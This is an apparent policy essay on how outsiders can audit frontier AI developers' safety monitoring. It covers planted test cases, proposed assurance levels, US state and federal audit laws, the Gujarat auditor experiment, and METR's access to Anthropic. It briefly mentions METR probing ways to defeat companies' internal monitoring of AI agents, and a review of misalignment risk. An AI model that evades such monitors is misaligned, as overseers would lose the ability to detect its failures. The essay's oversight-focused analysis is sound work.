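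Planted cases are a more efficient test for rare failures. The checker writes 200 conversations in which the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, adds them to the logs without telling the monitoring staff, and counts how many the staff find. If they find 180, the system's detection rate for cases like these is probably between 85% and 94%. If the checker planted only 20 cases and the staff found 18, the range would be 68% to 99%.

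The checker can also follow each planted case through the company. If the software flags 180 cases, reviewers recognise 120 of those as serious, and only 30 reach somebody with the authority to change the chatbot, better software would help little because most of the flagged cases are lost after the software catches them.

A checker who poses as a customer can't run this test reliably, because the chatbot will answer most questions correctly and leave the monitors little to detect. Somebody has to insert finished conversations into the company's systems, which requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to require it. Planted cases also test only for failures the checker has thought of. Reading random conversations can reveal others, so it makes sense to use both methods.

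Some outsiders already do related work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has looked for ways to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents internally.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. Only an audit at the top level could rule out deception by the company about something important.

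They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so by this account a company that tried to deceive its auditor today might well succeed.

The proposal covers more kinds of harm than the American laws on frontier AI do, including false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor would therefore have a reason to ask about the toddler's overdose. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the results of the company's preferred tests.

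Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Anthropic, for example, introduced three faults into Claude Code in about six weeks, so an audit completed just before the first would have been out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of the model's behaviour.

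Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain business if governments adopted it. The contributors also admit that auditing could degenerate into a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

### Auditors that the company hires

In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's SB 315 as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

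The Illinois Senate's engrossed version of SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company picks the auditor, and nothing in the text stops it from picking a different one the following year.

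The Illinois audit tests whether a developer complies with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as part of a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended, but this is only partly true. If a developer promises to review flagged requests about nerve agents once a month, the auditor would look for twelve reviews and assess the company's internal controls, but wouldn't have to say whether a month is too long to wait. The required audit also doesn't cover the 72-hour duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

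In Illinois, the auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary." The text doesn't mention interviews or access to computer systems, so an auditor who wanted to question reviewers or plant test cases might have to negotiate for permission. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, would require a similar yearly audit but lists "personnel" and "systems" among the things an auditor may see. Both texts let a company make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and limit their note-taking. Illinois receives the auditor's report with the company's redactions.

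### The experiment in Gujarat

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that reports problems. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat already required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Over two years, the economists changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left the rest unchanged.

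In the reformed group, factories no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when true pollution was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

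This is stronger evidence than most studies of management-based rules provide, because the economists assigned factories at random and measured pollution themselves. But they introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether repeat measurements alone would have worked if factories still chose their auditors.

AI auditors have much the same incentive. An auditor that hopes a developer will hire it again next year has a reason to be lenient, whatever the contract says about fees. It would probably be less likely to invent a number than to accept a narrow scope or give the company the benefit of the doubt, and this leniency is harder to detect.

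Repeat measurements are the hardest part of pollution auditing to apply to AI monitoring. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a monitoring plan is adequate. The closest equivalent is planting dangerous answers and counting how many the company's monitoring system catches. If an auditor reported that the system caught 95% of dangerous answers, but it caught only 120 of 200 new ones planted by a government team, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the auditor.

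Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can currently examine a frontier developer. Paying auditors centrally would be easier to copy. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a registration fee, and Congress could collect the money for auditors' pay the same way. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

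Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because factories had reason to fear how the regulator would respond. An honest report on a chatbot would achieve less if it went to an agency with no power to require changes.

### Verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would add a second, more demanding check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, this organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and "risk-monitoring" are adequate, while the yearly compliance audit checks only whether the developer follows its framework.

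The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those corrections were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Officials could read the unredacted report and challenge any redactions they considered too broad in the public version.

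The bill's standard is hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but researchers who tried to calculate such risks for biological weapons found too little evidence to set a threshold. The assessment covers only catastrophic risks, so a verifier could approve a developer whose chatbot regularly gave wrong drug doses.

The developer would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it. To discourage leniency, the bill relies mainly on revoking a verifier's licence if the models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This is a sensible incentive, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful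 misconduct. Few firms might risk taking the work without some protection, but this much would leave a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) go further in *Regulatory Markets* and propose letting licensed private regulators write some of the rules. (Clark works at Anthropic.) Governments would set the results they want and require companies to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulator could set technical requirements, build its own monitoring tools and fine companies that break its rules. A company could choose its regulator and switch to another.

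Hadfield and Clark argue that letting companies choose their private regulator would not reward leniency, because each regulator would need to achieve the government's required results to keep its licence. Regulators would therefore compete only on cost and efficiency. In banking, for example, officials could examine random transactions from each private regulator's customers to see how much money laundering it had missed.

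Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on the government being able to measure results. Governments can do this for some narrow tests of AI models. For example, Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a company notices unexpected failures. The proposal also needs enough customers to support several competing regulators, and the United States may have too few frontier developers, perhaps five to ten. It may work better for banks or employers that use AI than for the companies that build the largest models.

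### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies sometimes give independent researchers access without being legally required to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help attackers or competitors.

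METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not study whether Anthropic notices failures in models that customers are using, so its results don't show how well that monitoring works. The case is still a useful trial of outside access.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the estimate for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or three times.

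The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Someone who read only the public version would not have known this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

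METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

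The terms of access improved during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and made no redactions. InternetUA (2026) reports that under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto and limited redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, however, METR describes a broader right to redact any non-public information.

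Even with limited access, reviewers outside a company can produce useful criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

An evaluator with similar access could examine the monitoring of a deployed model by reading a sample of dismissed alarms and asking staff why they dismissed them. The evaluator would depend on staff feeling free to talk. According to InternetUA, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. Other companies could make written agreements with evaluators in advance about what staff may discuss. A law could also protect employees who answer an authorised auditor's questions in good faith.

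### The government's own inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and a company with something to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

Government inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for future business. Their usual weakness has been a lack of expertise or persistence, as in the inspection of American meat plants and Canadian railways. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough skill or can act quickly enough.

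The number of inspectors should be less of an obstacle for frontier AI than it was for 5,000 meat plants. METR's work at Anthropic took one person roughly half a year. Repeating it at five to ten American developers would take about three to five person-years. That would cover one subject once, and a proper check of monitoring would probably take longer, but a team of 20 or 30 could do a good deal. Hiring that team would be harder than funding enough positions, since AI companies want the same people and can generally pay them more.

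A government that couldn't hire that many people could let private verifiers do most of the assessments and have a small expert team repeat some of them. The FRONTIER Act would allow something close to this, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But a licensed verifier would carry out that assessment. To make the check more like Gujarat's, the government would need to choose a different verifier from the one the developer had hired, or send its own staff to plant the cases.
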